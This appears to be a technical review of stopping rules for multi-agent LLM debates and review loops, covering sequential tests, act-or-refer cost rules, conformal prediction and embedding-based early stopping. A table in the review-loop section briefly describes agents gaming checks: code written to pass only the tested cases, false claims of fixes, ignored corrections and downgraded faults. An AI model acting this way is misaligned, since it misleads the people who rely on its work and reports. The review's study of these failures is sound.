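The boundaries limit errors because any series of scores that reaches the upper one is at least 19 times as probable in a converged debate as in an unconverged one. Adding up all such series, an unconverged debate has at most 1/19 of a converged debate's probability of reaching that boundary, or at most 5.3%. (The result is slightly above 5% because Wald's formulas for the boundaries are approximations.)

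Even if both error rates are exactly 5%, more than 5% of the declared consensuses can be false. Suppose that only 10% of debates have converged. The test then declares consensus correctly in 9.5% of all debates and wrongly in 4.5%, so about a third of its declarations are false.

### A worked example

For an example, Morandi uses a Beta(6, 3) curve for converged debates, with an average score of 0.67, and a Beta(3.5, 6) curve for unconverged ones, with an average of 0.37. A score *s* then adds

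2.5 ln(*s*) − 3 ln(1 − *s*) − 0.577

to the running total. The table applies this formula to four debates with invented scores.

| Scores | Running total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.70 | 1.50, then 3.64 | Consensus at round 2 |
| 0.78 | 3.34 | Consensus at round 1 |
| 0.20 | −3.93 | No consensus at round 1 |
| 0.50 and 0.54 in turn, four times each | −0.07 after eight rounds | Limit reached |

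The first score, 0.65, favours convergence, but not strongly enough to stop. The second score adds 2.14, which takes the total past the stopping threshold of 2.94. In the last debate, the scores lie close to 0.52, where the two curves meet and a score provides no evidence either way.

Morandi's paper gives 3.50 for a score of 0.78 and says the curves meet at about 0.55, but the curves give 3.34 and 0.52. These errors would not change the outcomes above. There is a larger discrepancy in how often one score is enough to end a debate. With these curves, a first score above about 0.755 or below about 0.267 ends the debate. This should happen in 31% of converged debates and 28% of unconverged ones, but Morandi reports that about 22% of simulated debates ended at round 1, so the simulated round counts may be somewhat too high.

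### The test on real questions

Morandi's experiment with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, introduced in the first section, used 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MMLU. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Morandi also tested two other procedures on the same questions, a majority vote on one answer from each agent and a five-round debate.

| Benchmark and procedure | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
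|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, single vote | 99.0% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 99.0% | 5.00 | 15.00 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K, sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 | 12.1 |
| MMLU, single vote | 94.4% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 12.0 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 93.8% | 5.00 | 15.00 | 52.5 |
| MMLU, sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 | 116.1 |

On GSM8K the test usually took four calls, one for each agent's answer and one for the judge's score, so it stopped before any agent had read another's answer. In effect, it took a single vote and paid for a judge to approve it. The single vote was just as accurate as the five-round debate and needed one call fewer than the test, so most of the test's saving came from skipping rounds that had not improved accuracy in the first place. (The reported average of 1.01 rounds can't be quite right. Morandi also reports that 0.5% of the questions, or one in 200,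 ran to the limit of eight, which alone would raise the average to 1.035.)

The two-point drop in accuracy on GSM8K comes to four questions and is not statistically significant. The sample is so small that the result is also compatible with a true loss of four points, so it doesn't show that the procedures are equally accurate. Morandi acknowledges that none of the accuracy differences is significant and that these benchmarks are too easy for such strong models, so they can't reveal small differences.

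On MMLU, the sequential test almost always ran to its limit. The accuracy figures exclude questions that Morandi dropped after parsing and filtering the answers: two for the vote, five for the five-round debate and nine for the sequential test. Counting these as wrong would make the scores 93.5%, 91.5% and 90.0%. Those differences are not significant either, but they don't suggest that the extra rounds helped.

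### What the calibration measured

For real questions, Morandi replaced the curves in the worked example with new ones, fitted for each benchmark to a calibration set of 40 separate questions. He took *f*₁ from debates that ended with the right answer and *f*₀ from debates that ended with a wrong one. The test's upper boundary therefore now indicates that the scores resemble those of debates that ended with the right answer, and a debate can end in "no consensus" even though its agents agree.

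The new curves address a more useful question, since agents can agree on a wrong answer. But the judge still scores only how closely their positions match, and on multiple-choice questions the agents usually agree whether they are right or wrong. On MMLU, the average score was 0.93 in debates that ended with the right answer and 0.95 in those that ended with a wrong one, so the scores were of little use for telling the two apart. Morandi suggests that a judge might do better if it read the whole debate or considered the agents' confidence in individual words.

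Morandi explains the MMLU result by saying that the running total stayed between the boundaries until the rounds ran out. The published curves imply that the total could not have reached the lower boundary, so the test could not return "no consensus" on MMLU. The most negative contribution any score can make is about −0.30, so eight rounds could lower the total only to about −2.4. A perfect score of 1 adds only about 0.07, so eight perfect scores add less than 0.6, which is too little to reach the upper boundary. The test could return "consensus" only after a run of low scores, because low scores happened to be slightly more typical of debates that ended with the right answer.

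The GSM8K curves have a related fault. The fitted curve for debates that ended right, Beta(0.55, 0.10), rises steeply near both 0 and 1, while the curve for debates that ended wrong is a narrow hump around 0.38. A score of 0.10, which should indicate strong disagreement, therefore adds about 5.9 to the evidence for consensus and immediately produces the outcome "consensus". Only a first score between about 0.33 and 0.42 ends the debate in "no consensus". Morandi rejected a more flexible type of curve because a higher score would not always have counted as stronger evidence for consensus, but the Beta curves he fitted have the same defect. A designer could avoid it by requiring the evidence for consensus to rise with the score.

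The calibration sets were probably too small to fit the curves for wrong answers reliably. A set of 40 questions would contain on average fewer than one wrong answer on GSM8K, where accuracy was 99%, and between two and three on MMLU, where it was 94%. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates for practical use, but the number that end in a wrong answer matters more. To collect 30 wrong answers, a designer would need about 500 questions at 94% accuracy and 3,000 at 99%.

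Even so, Morandi makes a good case for calibration as an early check. By comparing the judge's scores for debates that ended in right and wrong answers, a designer can find out whether the scores are informative for that kind of task before using the system on live questions. Wang and colleagues also rely on calibration, but they use prediction sets built from the agents' own probabilities instead of a judge's score.

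### Independent scores and a fixed state

Wald's error limits assume that the scores are independent of each other, given whether the debate has converged. Scores from the same debate are unlikely to meet this condition, because the agents carry their positions from one round to the next. With the curves from the worked example, two scores of 0.65 give a total of 2.99, and the debate ends in consensus. If the agents only repeat themselves in the second round, the judge scores the same positions twice and the test counts the second score as new evidence.

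Morandi simulated scores with different correlations between rounds. Without correlation, the two error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%, well below the chosen 5%, because the total usually overshoots a boundary. With a correlation of 0.6, they rose to 6.5% and 7.2%. Morandi considers correlations between 0.2 and 0.5 plausible for real debates, which would keep the error rates near or below 5%, but the correlation could be much higher once agents have stopped changing their answers. Correlation hardly affected the GSM8K run, where one score was usually enough to stop.

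The test also assumes that a debate is either converged or unconverged from the start, but debate is meant to move agents from one state to the other. Suppose the scores are 0.40, 0.40, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. The total falls to −2.67 after two rounds, and the later scores must make up for that before the test declares consensus at round 5. If the agents had needed a third round at 0.40 before converging, the total would have reached −4.01 and the debate would have ended at round 3 with no consensus.

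A test for change would fit this situation better. In the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, the total never falls below zero, so old evidence against convergence can't accumulate. With the same scores and upper boundary, this test would stop at round 4. It has no lower boundary, so it would need a round limit for debates that never converge, and its false-alarm rate would need to be calibrated separately.

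### When the test should continue

Morandi's use of the lower boundary is also contradictory. He defines the hypothesis of no convergence as a state in which one more round is justified, yet the test ends the debate when it accepts that hypothesis. A low score is evidence that the agents disagree now, but many debates converge after a period of disagreement. In the twelve-round experiment by Batra and colleagues, nearly all the groups that began in disagreement became unanimous, though often on a wrong answer.

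To justify ending a debate at the lower boundary, a designer would need evidence that further rounds are unlikely to help. The designer could gather it by running calibration debates to a high round limit, then comparing the early scores of debates that eventually improved with the early scores of debates that didn't. The designer would decide separately what the system should do after a "no consensus" outcome.

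The test can run too long when the scores stay between the boundaries. Morandi argues that it was right to keep going on MMLU because the scores gave no reason to stop, but they gave no reason to continue either, and each round took four more model calls. If a judge's score can't show whether another round will help, the choice should depend on how much rounds help on average, and on MMLU the single vote did as well as five rounds. The scoring rule that Michael and colleagues gave their human judges handles this case better, because a judge who expects to learn nothing from the next round saves 0.05 by stopping.

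### The simulated comparison with simpler rules

Morandi also compared the test with two simpler rules on scores simulated from the curves in the worked example. The sequential test identified the right hypothesis 98.3% of the time and averaged 2.38 rounds. A rule that declared consensus at the first score of 0.85 or higher was right 79.5% of the time and averaged 6.79 rounds. A rule that stopped when two successive scores differed by at most 0.05 was right 50.1% of the time and averaged 5.14 rounds.

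The setup of this comparison strongly favours the sequential test. The simulation drew independent scores from the same curves the test used, so the test's assumptions were guaranteed to hold. Morandi also states that he chose the curves to produce the intended average number of rounds. The simulated saving of about half the rounds of a five-round debate was therefore a planning target, but the real tests averaged 1.01 and 7.99 rounds.

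The threshold of 0.85 was also a poor choice for these curves, since only about 10% of scores from converged debates are that high. A rule that declares consensus if a single score is above 0.52 would be right about 83% of the time after one round. The sequential test would still be more accurate, but its advantage over a well-chosen threshold is much smaller than over the one Morandi tested.

The stability rule could not work here because successive scores were independent draws, so a small difference between two of them was almost no evidence of convergence. In a real debate, agents can repeat or revise their earlier positions, and a stability rule depends on that link between rounds. A fair comparison would have to run all three rules on the same recorded debates, with each threshold chosen on a separate calibration set.

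## Deciding whether to act on the result or refer it to a person

A stopping rule determines when a deliberation ends, but not whether anyone should act on the answer. Morandi describes his sequential test as a control on computation that "does not improve an answer by itself". A 92% chance of being right may be enough for sorting customer emails but far too low for setting a drug dose. The two deliberations could run for the same number of rounds and end with the same votes, so the decision to act also depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the votes don't measure.

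### The cost rule

The standard rule for this choice comes from pattern recognition, where a system sorts inputs such as images into classes and may "reject" an input by declining to classify it. Chow derived the best rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Highleyman (1962) had already credited Chow with the general solution and described the simple case, in which every error carries the same loss, a rejection carries a smaller loss and a right answer carries none.

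Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a referral. Acting on the answer costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, so the system should act if

(1 − *p*)*E* < *R*, or *p* > 1 − *R*/*E*.

If an error costs 100 and a referral costs 10, the system should act when its confidence is above 90%. At 95%, acting has an expected cost of 5, half that of a referral. At 84%, the expected cost is 16, so the case should go to a person. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out the same rule for any number of possible answers, with confidence defined as the probability of the most likely one.

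This version assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, a referral costs 10 + 5 = 15, and the system should act when it is more than 85% likely to be right. More generally, with these costs, it should refer a case only when its own chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than ten percentage points. Designers should measure the reviewer's error rate on referred cases, which are probably harder than average.

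The system only needs to determine whether the probability that a result is correct is above the threshold for acting. If a referral is one fifth as bad as an error, that threshold is 80%, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. But if agents claim 95% confidence and are right 80% of the time, a rule that relies on their stated confidence will act when it should refer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

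### When another round pays

The system can also postpone the choice by running another round. Suppose a round costs 1 and the current answer has an 84% chance of being right. Past deliberations suggest a 40% chance that the round will raise this to 95%, and a 60% chance that it will lower it to 76.7%. In the first case the system would act, at an expected cost of 5. In the second it would refer, at a cost of 10. The expected loss is

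1 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.

An immediate referral costs 10, so the round pays.

The round is worth running because one of its outcomes would change the decision, even though average confidence would stay the same (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 76.7% = 84%). If the better outcome were only 92% and the worse one 78.7%, the expected loss would be 1 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.2, and the system should refer the result at once. A round has no value if all its possible outcomes lead to the same decision, even if it would bring the agents closer together.

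Another round can be worth running even when confidence is already above the threshold for acting. At 93% confidence, acting has an expected loss of 7. If another round would raise confidence to 96% with probability 0.8 or lower it to 81% with probability 0.2, the expected loss falls to 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.2, where 1 is the loss from running the round and 10 is the loss from referring the case to a person. The round helps because it may stop a mistaken action.

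A designer can estimate these chances from a calibration set by recording how confidence changed from round to round in past deliberations. The calculation works backwards from the round limit, where the system can only act or refer. Looking just one round ahead can undervalue continuing, because a case may need two rounds to cross the threshold.

### Conformal prediction sets

Both calculations need a reliable probability, and language models' stated confidence is a poor substitute. In their work on MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues instead used conformal prediction, which turns rough scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

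1. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the system averages them.
2. For each case in a calibration set, the system subtracts the averaged probability of the right answer from 1. A high score means that the agents gave the right answer little probability.
3. The system sorts the *n* scores from low to high and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted share of misses. This score is *q*.
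4. For a new question, the system keeps every answer with an averaged probability of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it refers the case with the list. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

The mathematics calibration set had 675 questions. With α at 5%, the position is 676 × 0.95 = 642.2, which rounds up to 643. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 676 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 643/676 (95.1%) chance of falling within the first 643, in which case the set contains the right answer.

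This coverage guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are badly wrong, although the sets then become larger. It can fail if the new questions differ from the calibration questions, for example if they come from another year's exam. On the test questions, coverage at each round was between 93.0% and 97.6%. With the second team of models, coverage in physics was only 90.5% to 92.6%.

### One distribution under different thresholds

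Suppose the averaged probabilities for a question's answer options are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and zero for the rest. The table applies the thresholds that Wang and colleagues obtained for round 3.

| Field and accepted misses | *q* | Threshold | Answers kept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 5% | 0.740 | 0.26 | 0.80 | Act |
| Engineering, 5% | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | Refer with three candidates |
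| Mathematics, 10% | 0.126 | 0.874 | None | Full review |

A low threshold makes action harder because it keeps more rival answers in the set. The agents' majority vote was right on only 80.0% of engineering questions, so a set that contains the right answer 95% of the time has to include answers the agents had nearly rejected. In mathematics the vote was right 94.2% of the time, so the top answer alone nearly met the 95% target.

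In the last row, accepting more misses unexpectedly turns an action into a review. This happens because the top answer alone already misses less than 10% of the time in mathematics. To bring coverage down towards 90%, the procedure also discards some top answers, leaving empty sets.

The method differs from the cost rule in another way. With the mathematics threshold of 0.26, probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 also leave a single answer, so the system would act even though the agents gave that answer less than even odds. The guarantee covers how often sets contain the right answer across all cases, not among single-answer sets alone. A wrong single answer counts as a miss, so at a fixed round at most about 5% of all cases can end in a wrong action. But if the system acts on only 6% of cases, most of its actions could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

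Averaging also hides who disagreed. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, a method for checking steps of reasoning about images, compare scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The averages are equal, but one judge in the second group has a serious doubt. A reviewer of a referred case would benefit from seeing each agent's probabilities as well as the average.

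### Errors caught and right answers held back

In the main experiment, a conformal set with more than one answer at round 3 flagged the question for referral. This happened on 480 of the 586 questions that ended in wrong consensus (81.9%) and on 31.9% of the 3,434 that ended in correct consensus.

That 31.9% is about 1,097 questions, so the method flagged about 1,577 in total. Of the flagged answers, 480 were wrong, or about 30%, compared with 106 of the 2,443 answers it let through, or 4.3%. If a wrong answer costs 100 and a referral costs 10, referral is worthwhile when the error rate is above 10%, so it makes sense to refer the flagged answers and accept the rest. If a referral cost 40, referring the flagged group as a whole would no longer be worthwhile.

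The totals hide large differences between fields. The last column of the table comes from the published counts and rates.

| Field | Wrong among all unanimous answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.3% | 11.4% | 0.6% | 50% (4 of 8) |
| Physics | 9.2% | 70.7% | 8.4% | 46% |
| Chemistry | 11.3% | 82.5% | 18.8% | 36% |
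| Economics | 12.1% | 62.0% | 26.5% | 24% |
| Health | 16.7% | 88.1% | 69.3% | 20% |
| Psychology | 17.4% | 91.2% | 43.3% | 31% |
| Engineering | 18.1% | 88.0% | 41.1% | 32% |
| Law | 32.0% | 97.5% | 95.9% | 32% |

In physics and chemistry a flag was a useful warning, since flagged answers were several times as likely to be wrong as unanimous answers in general. In law a flag carried almost no information, because the method caught nearly every error only by flagging nearly every answer. In mathematics the method missed 31 of 35 errors.

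When the system acted as soon as a set contained a single answer, it resolved only 6.2% of law questions automatically, about 34 of 551. Allowing a 10% miss rate raised this to 20.9%. For law questions resolved before the last round, 90.0% of answers were right, compared with 67.9% under the agreement rule, but the 90.0% is based on about 30 questions. Wang and colleagues rightly attribute the gain to selection, since the agents did not reason any better.

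With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer and 10 for a referral, it is still sensible to send most law questions to a person, because unanimous answers were wrong about a third of the time. A designer who knew this from the calibration set could skip the debate, send every law question to a reviewer, and lose little by doing so. The candidate lists sent with the referrals still contained an average of 6.9 of the ten options.

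### Simple thresholds catch nearly as many errors

Wang and colleagues also tested three simpler rules on the same averaged probabilities. The first was to act if the top probability was at least 0.95. The second tuned that cut-off for each field, to act on as many calibration cases as possible while keeping at least 95% of the answers acted on correct. The third tuned a cut-off in the same way on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. The table adds the average cost per unanimous answer, assuming that an error costs 100, a referral costs 10 and the reviewer is always right.

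| Rule at round 3 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every unanimous answer | 0% | 0% | 14.6 |
| Refer every answer | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% | 6.6 |
| Top probability at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 6.5 |
| Tuned top probability | 79.7% | 33.5% | 7.0 |
| Tuned entropy | 80.0% | 35.1% | 7.1 |

The fixed cut-off of 0.95 let through 15 more errors than the conformal sets but held back about 176 fewer correct answers. Given this trade-off, the two methods are practically equal. In mathematics, the cut-off flagged 60.0% of the errors, compared with 11.4% for the sets.

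Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules are competitive, but they argue for the conformal method because it gives a coverage guarantee and a list of candidate answers. The list can help when it is short, as in chemistry, where it averaged 1.8 answers. A system that only needs to decide whether to act or refer can use a plain threshold if the designer checks it on past cases.

### Choosing the round after seeing the results

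The coverage guarantee applies to a round fixed before the deliberation starts, so it does not hold if the system waits for the first round in which only one answer remains. The system would then be selecting a set because it is small, and small sets are more likely to exclude the right answer.

Suppose a system runs four rounds on 1,000 questions, and the sets in each round miss the right answer on 50 of them. Always using the last round gives 50 misses. In the worst case for stopping at a single-answer set, each round misses on a different 50 questions, and each set that misses has one answer while the other rounds' sets for that question have several. The system then returns all 200 misses, so coverage is 95% in each round but 80% for the sets it returns.

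In practice, misses in different rounds overlap because the same hard questions cause trouble in every round. In mathematics, the system built by Wang and colleagues acted on 98.2% of questions, and the published figures imply that about 36 of 676 cases, or 5.3%, ended in a wrong action, just above the accepted 5%. The result is reassuring for mathematics, but it was measured on one test set, and Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee for the policy.

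One remedy is to divide the accepted miss rate among the rounds. With four rounds at 1.25% each, the chance of a miss in at least one round is at most 5%, so the system can use the result from any round. However, a lower miss rate per round requires larger sets. When Wang and colleagues accepted a miss rate of only 1%, the sets in law averaged 9.2 of the ten options after one exchange, and the system resolved no law questions. In chemistry, the average grew from 6.0 options in round 1 to 8.3 in round 2.

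Debate causes this growth. As agents converge, they give almost no probability to the options they reject, including the right answer on questions where they are confidently wrong. Including the right answer on those few questions requires a threshold near zero, which lets nearly every option into every set. Extra rounds can therefore make a strict guarantee less useful even while they raise accuracy.

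*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) offers a different remedy for neural networks that can answer from a layer before the final one. It requires every set the network may return to contain the final layer's set, so stopping early cannot lose a right answer that the final set would have kept. This requirement would be hard to meet in a deliberation, because before stopping with a single answer, the system would have to rule out any other answer entering the set in later rounds.

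### Bounds that hold in every round

A second method from the same group directly estimates how likely the leading answer is to be right. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) summarise each debate by two numbers, the top averaged probability and its lead over the runner-up. After each round, the system finds the most similar calibration debates at the same round and works out how often their leading answers were right. It then subtracts allowances for sampling error and for differences between those debates and the new one. If the result reaches a threshold, the system acts. Otherwise it continues the debate, and if the result is still below the threshold after the last round, it refers the case to a person.

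The allowance for sampling error is

√(ln(*TK*/δ) / 2*k*),

where *T* is the number of rounds, *K* the number of neighbourhood sizes tried, *k* the number of similar debates and δ the accepted chance that any of the bounds is too high. Including *T* makes the bounds hold in all rounds at once, so the stopping round may depend on the results. With the study's values of four rounds, three sizes and δ = 3%, the allowance for 512 similar debates is 7.6 percentage points. Checking a single round would reduce it only to 6.7.

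Sampling error is the larger obstacle. Even if all 512 debates ended in right answers, the bound could not exceed 92.4%. Reaching the 90% that the cost rule requires in the example above would take at least 500 right answers, even if nothing were subtracted for differences between debates.

The guarantee also assumes that the two numbers lose little information about the rest of the debate, and the study allows two percentage points for this loss. That may be too little, since unanimous answers in the group's other experiment were much less reliable after a dispute. The two numbers do not record whether there was a dispute, though they may capture some of the difference in reliability.

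On MMLU-Pro, the system acted on 71.1% of questions and was right on 93.9% of those. If a wrong action counts as a loss of 100 and a referral as a loss of 10, the average loss is about 7.3 per question, compared with 10 for referring everything and about 16 for always acting on the last round's answer. Two simple confidence thresholds, tuned to act on the same share of questions, gave accuracies of 93.8% and 94.2%. Wang and colleagues accept that their method does not select better answers, but argue that its advantage is that it sets the threshold before use, based on a declared limit on wrong actions.

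The declared limits were too loose to give that argument much support. On MMLU-Pro, the limit allowed errors on 38% of all questions, but acting on every final answer would have been wrong only about 16% of the time. The limit was 1.3 to 4.4 times the final error rate across the six benchmarks, so a system that never referred a case would also have met it. The method selected fairly reliable answers in practice, but the formal guarantee added little.

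### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

Dividing the accepted errors between rounds requires a round limit. Ordinary tests lose their guarantees when a researcher keeps checking the data and stops at a convenient moment, so statisticians have developed methods based on e-values, which need no round limit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

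In a deliberation, the hypothesis could be that a particular answer is wrong. The bettor starts with one unit and bets after each round on whether the agents' positions will look as they usually do when such an answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the bets are fair and large winnings are unlikely. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses as its basis, limits the probability that the winnings ever reach *c* to 1/*c*. A system that acts when they reach 20 would therefore accept a given wrong answer at most 5% of the time, no matter how many rounds it runs or how often it checks.

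Morandi's running total is the logarithm of such winnings if his curves give the right probability for each score given all earlier rounds. The curves ignore the earlier rounds, so a valid version would have to model how positions usually change from one round to the next when the answer is wrong. That again requires calibration debates that ended in errors.

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses Ville's inequality to construct prediction sets that keep their coverage guarantee whenever the process stops. In a deliberation, such sets would let the system act as soon as the set contains only one answer, without losing that guarantee. They would not guarantee that 95% of these single answers are right.

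In an example from *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022), an interval that remains valid at any stopping time is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one. The width of such intervals usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so matching the standard interval's precision takes about twice as much data. For a deliberation with a limit of four rounds, bounds that cover only those four may be narrower. Methods valid at any stopping time are more useful when the number of rounds isn't known in advance.

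## Stopping rules in review loops

Agents in a debate answer the same question every round, so a system can compare their answers across rounds. In a review loop, one agent writes a draft, another criticises it, and the first revises it. A round is one draft and its review. The text changes every round, and an approval covers only the draft the reviewer has just read. A revision may fix one fault and introduce another, so the reviewer has to check each draft afresh.

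The roles are also unequal, since the drafter has no vote on whether its work is finished and the reviewer is usually prompted to find faults. Almost any text can be improved, so the reviewer can find another fault in every round. Debating agents tend to agree if they talk for long enough, but a drafter and a reviewer may not.

### The usual exits

A designer can end the loop in several ways, and a draft that has not improved can pass through all of them.

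| Exit | How the loop can end without a better draft |
|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | The reviewer overlooks a fault, or believes the drafter's claim to have fixed it |
| Tests pass | The tests cover too little, or the drafter writes code that handles only the tested cases |
| No serious objection remains | The reviewer downgrades a serious fault to a minor one |
| Draft stops changing | The drafter ignores the corrections and repeats its text |
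| Limit reached | This exit sets no condition on the draft |

The fourth row describes a real problem, since Pitre and colleagues list ignored corrections among the failures in their taxonomy.

An approval rule can fail because the reviewer rejects a finished draft or approves a bad one. If the reviewer wrongly objects to a finished draft 80% of the time, it will need five reviews on average to approve one, and there is a 26% chance that it still won't have done so after six. Suppose instead that the draft is bad, the drafter never fixes it, and the reviewer overlooks the faults 10% of the time. The probability that at least one of six reviews ends in approval is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, because each round gives the reviewer another chance to miss the faults.

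Requiring two separate approvals of the same draft would lower that chance to about 6%. It would also make the first error more likely, because a finished draft would pass both reviews only 4% of the time. These figures assume that the reviews are independent, which is doubtful if the same model writes them all.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Agents that were unaware of their termination condition accounted for 12.4% of the failures, about twice the share for agents that stopped too early (6.2%). The 14 shares add up to about 100%, so they show how failures divide between types, not how often runs fail.

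Cemri and colleagues also found that verifying agents often made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled. In one attempted repair, they modified ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. The new version stopped only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the drafter had dealt with the reviews, or when it reached a maximum number of iterations. Results improved, but many tasks still failed.

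### Measuring how much a draft changes

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, applies a stability rule to drafts by comparing their embeddings. A small model turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, called *e*, and texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The distance between successive drafts is

*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁),

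which is 0 if the two lists point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. In a worked example, the loop stops once the distance has been below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds. This requirement of a second quiet round is called a patience window, and it means that the loop cannot stop on distance before round 3.

The example question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, and the reference answer was no. The first four drafts had 16, 82, 110 and 162 words. The embedding distances between consecutive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at round 4, even though the fourth draft was 47% longer than the third. The distance of 0.007 shows that the draft was still about the same subject, but it is much weaker evidence that the drafter had finished revising. An embedding can also change very little when an answer switches from yes to no, which is the change that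 matters most here.

Small changes can also add up, because the rule compares each draft only with the previous one. Two successive changes of 0.05 satisfy the rule, but if both go in the same direction, the last draft is 0.195 away from the one two rounds earlier, more than three times the threshold.

### The quality condition

A draft can stop changing while it is still poor, so Shrivastava adds an Information Score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of a judge's ratings of each draft on four measures: faithfulness to the retrieved passages, relevance to the question, and the precision and recall of the passages themselves. As usually defined, precision and recall of the passages don't depend on the draft, and none of the four measures directly tests whether the answer is right. The judge also receives the reference answer, which a live system would not have.

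According to the paper, the loop halts only when the draft has stopped changing and the score has stopped rising, but the published code halts when either happens. The results fit the code. The full rule stopped after 2.40 rounds on average and the distance test alone after 3.92, and a rule that needed both conditions could hardly have stopped earlier than the distance test alone. An average of 2.40 also implies that at least 60% of the questions ended at round 2, the earliest round in which a score can fail to rise.

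If the judge's scores are noisy and two drafts are equally good, the second will score lower about half the time. The full rule then stops and returns the second draft, even though the first scored higher. Returning the earlier draft would be an easy fix.

The critic can also end the loop by approving a draft, but this practically never happened in the experiments. A rule that relied on approval alone ran for an average of six rounds, the maximum. Perhaps the critic always found another fault. It may also have approved drafts without beginning its reply with "APPROVED", the only form of approval the code recognised.

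### What is proved and what is conjectured

Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends within its round limit. The proof relies on a counter that goes up by one each round and on the last check in the code, which halts the loop when the counter reaches the maximum. Any loop with an enforced round limit has the same guarantee, whatever other exits the designer adds.

An earlier version of the project claimed that revision is a contraction, a step that brings any two drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeated revision would then lead to the same final draft from any starting draft. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has established such a factor for language models, and because a model can give different outputs for the same prompt.

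The remaining claim is a conjecture that the distances between successive drafts do not grow on average. Shrivastava tested it on 300 distances from 60 questions. The distances tended to shrink from round to round, and 80% were below 0.06. But the distance fell at every step on only about 5% of the questions, or roughly three of the 60. Distances should also shrink if a draft keeps getting longer, because each addition makes up a smaller part of the text. The result is therefore weak evidence that drafts settle on a final version.

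### Replaying every rule on the same drafts

If each stopping rule runs on its own drafts, one rule may look better only because its drafts happened to be better. To avoid this, Shrivastava generated and saved one set of six drafts for each question. A program then applied each rule to the saved drafts and recorded where the rule would have stopped. Any difference between two rules on a question must therefore come from where they stopped.

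The method also needed only 360 drafts for the 60 test questions, whereas running the six practical rules in the table below separately would have needed about 1,340. The judge scored each distinct draft once, and every rule that stopped at that draft used the same score.

Replay works because these rules use the drafts without affecting what the agents write. It would not work for a rule that does affect it, such as one where the drafter is told that its next draft will be the last. Replay also can't show what would have happened after round 6, or how much a rule's stopping point varies between runs on the same question. Within those limits, it would also work for debates, and it would provide the fair comparison of stopping rules that Morandi's simulation did not.

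Shrivastava also counts the tokens used to run a rule separately from those used to measure its result. The distance test uses a small local model, so it adds no paid tokens. The full rule uses the judge's score in every round to decide whether to stop, so its total includes the judge's tokens.

### Savings and quality

The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages. Llama-3.1-8B was the drafter, the critic and the judge. The table gives the results on the 60 test questions, with token use relative to six fixed rounds.

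| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Information Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed rounds | 6.0 | 11,070 | 0.670 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | Same | 0.670 |
| Distance test | 3.92 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Three fixed rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Full rule with quality score | 2.40 | +129% | 0.666 |
| Highest-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | 0.785 |

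The distance test saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. Three fixed rounds saved 53% and scored about the same, so a lower round limit did better than the test. Stopping at the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest of any practical rule, though its lead over six rounds could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

"No detectable loss" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Shrivastava tested whether any loss was smaller than 0.02, and the distance test did not pass. Its published p-value is compatible with a loss of about 0.03.

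Shrivastava acknowledges that HotpotQA's short answers give a drafter little to improve. A long report or a program may need several rounds, and these results can't show which stopping rule would suit it.

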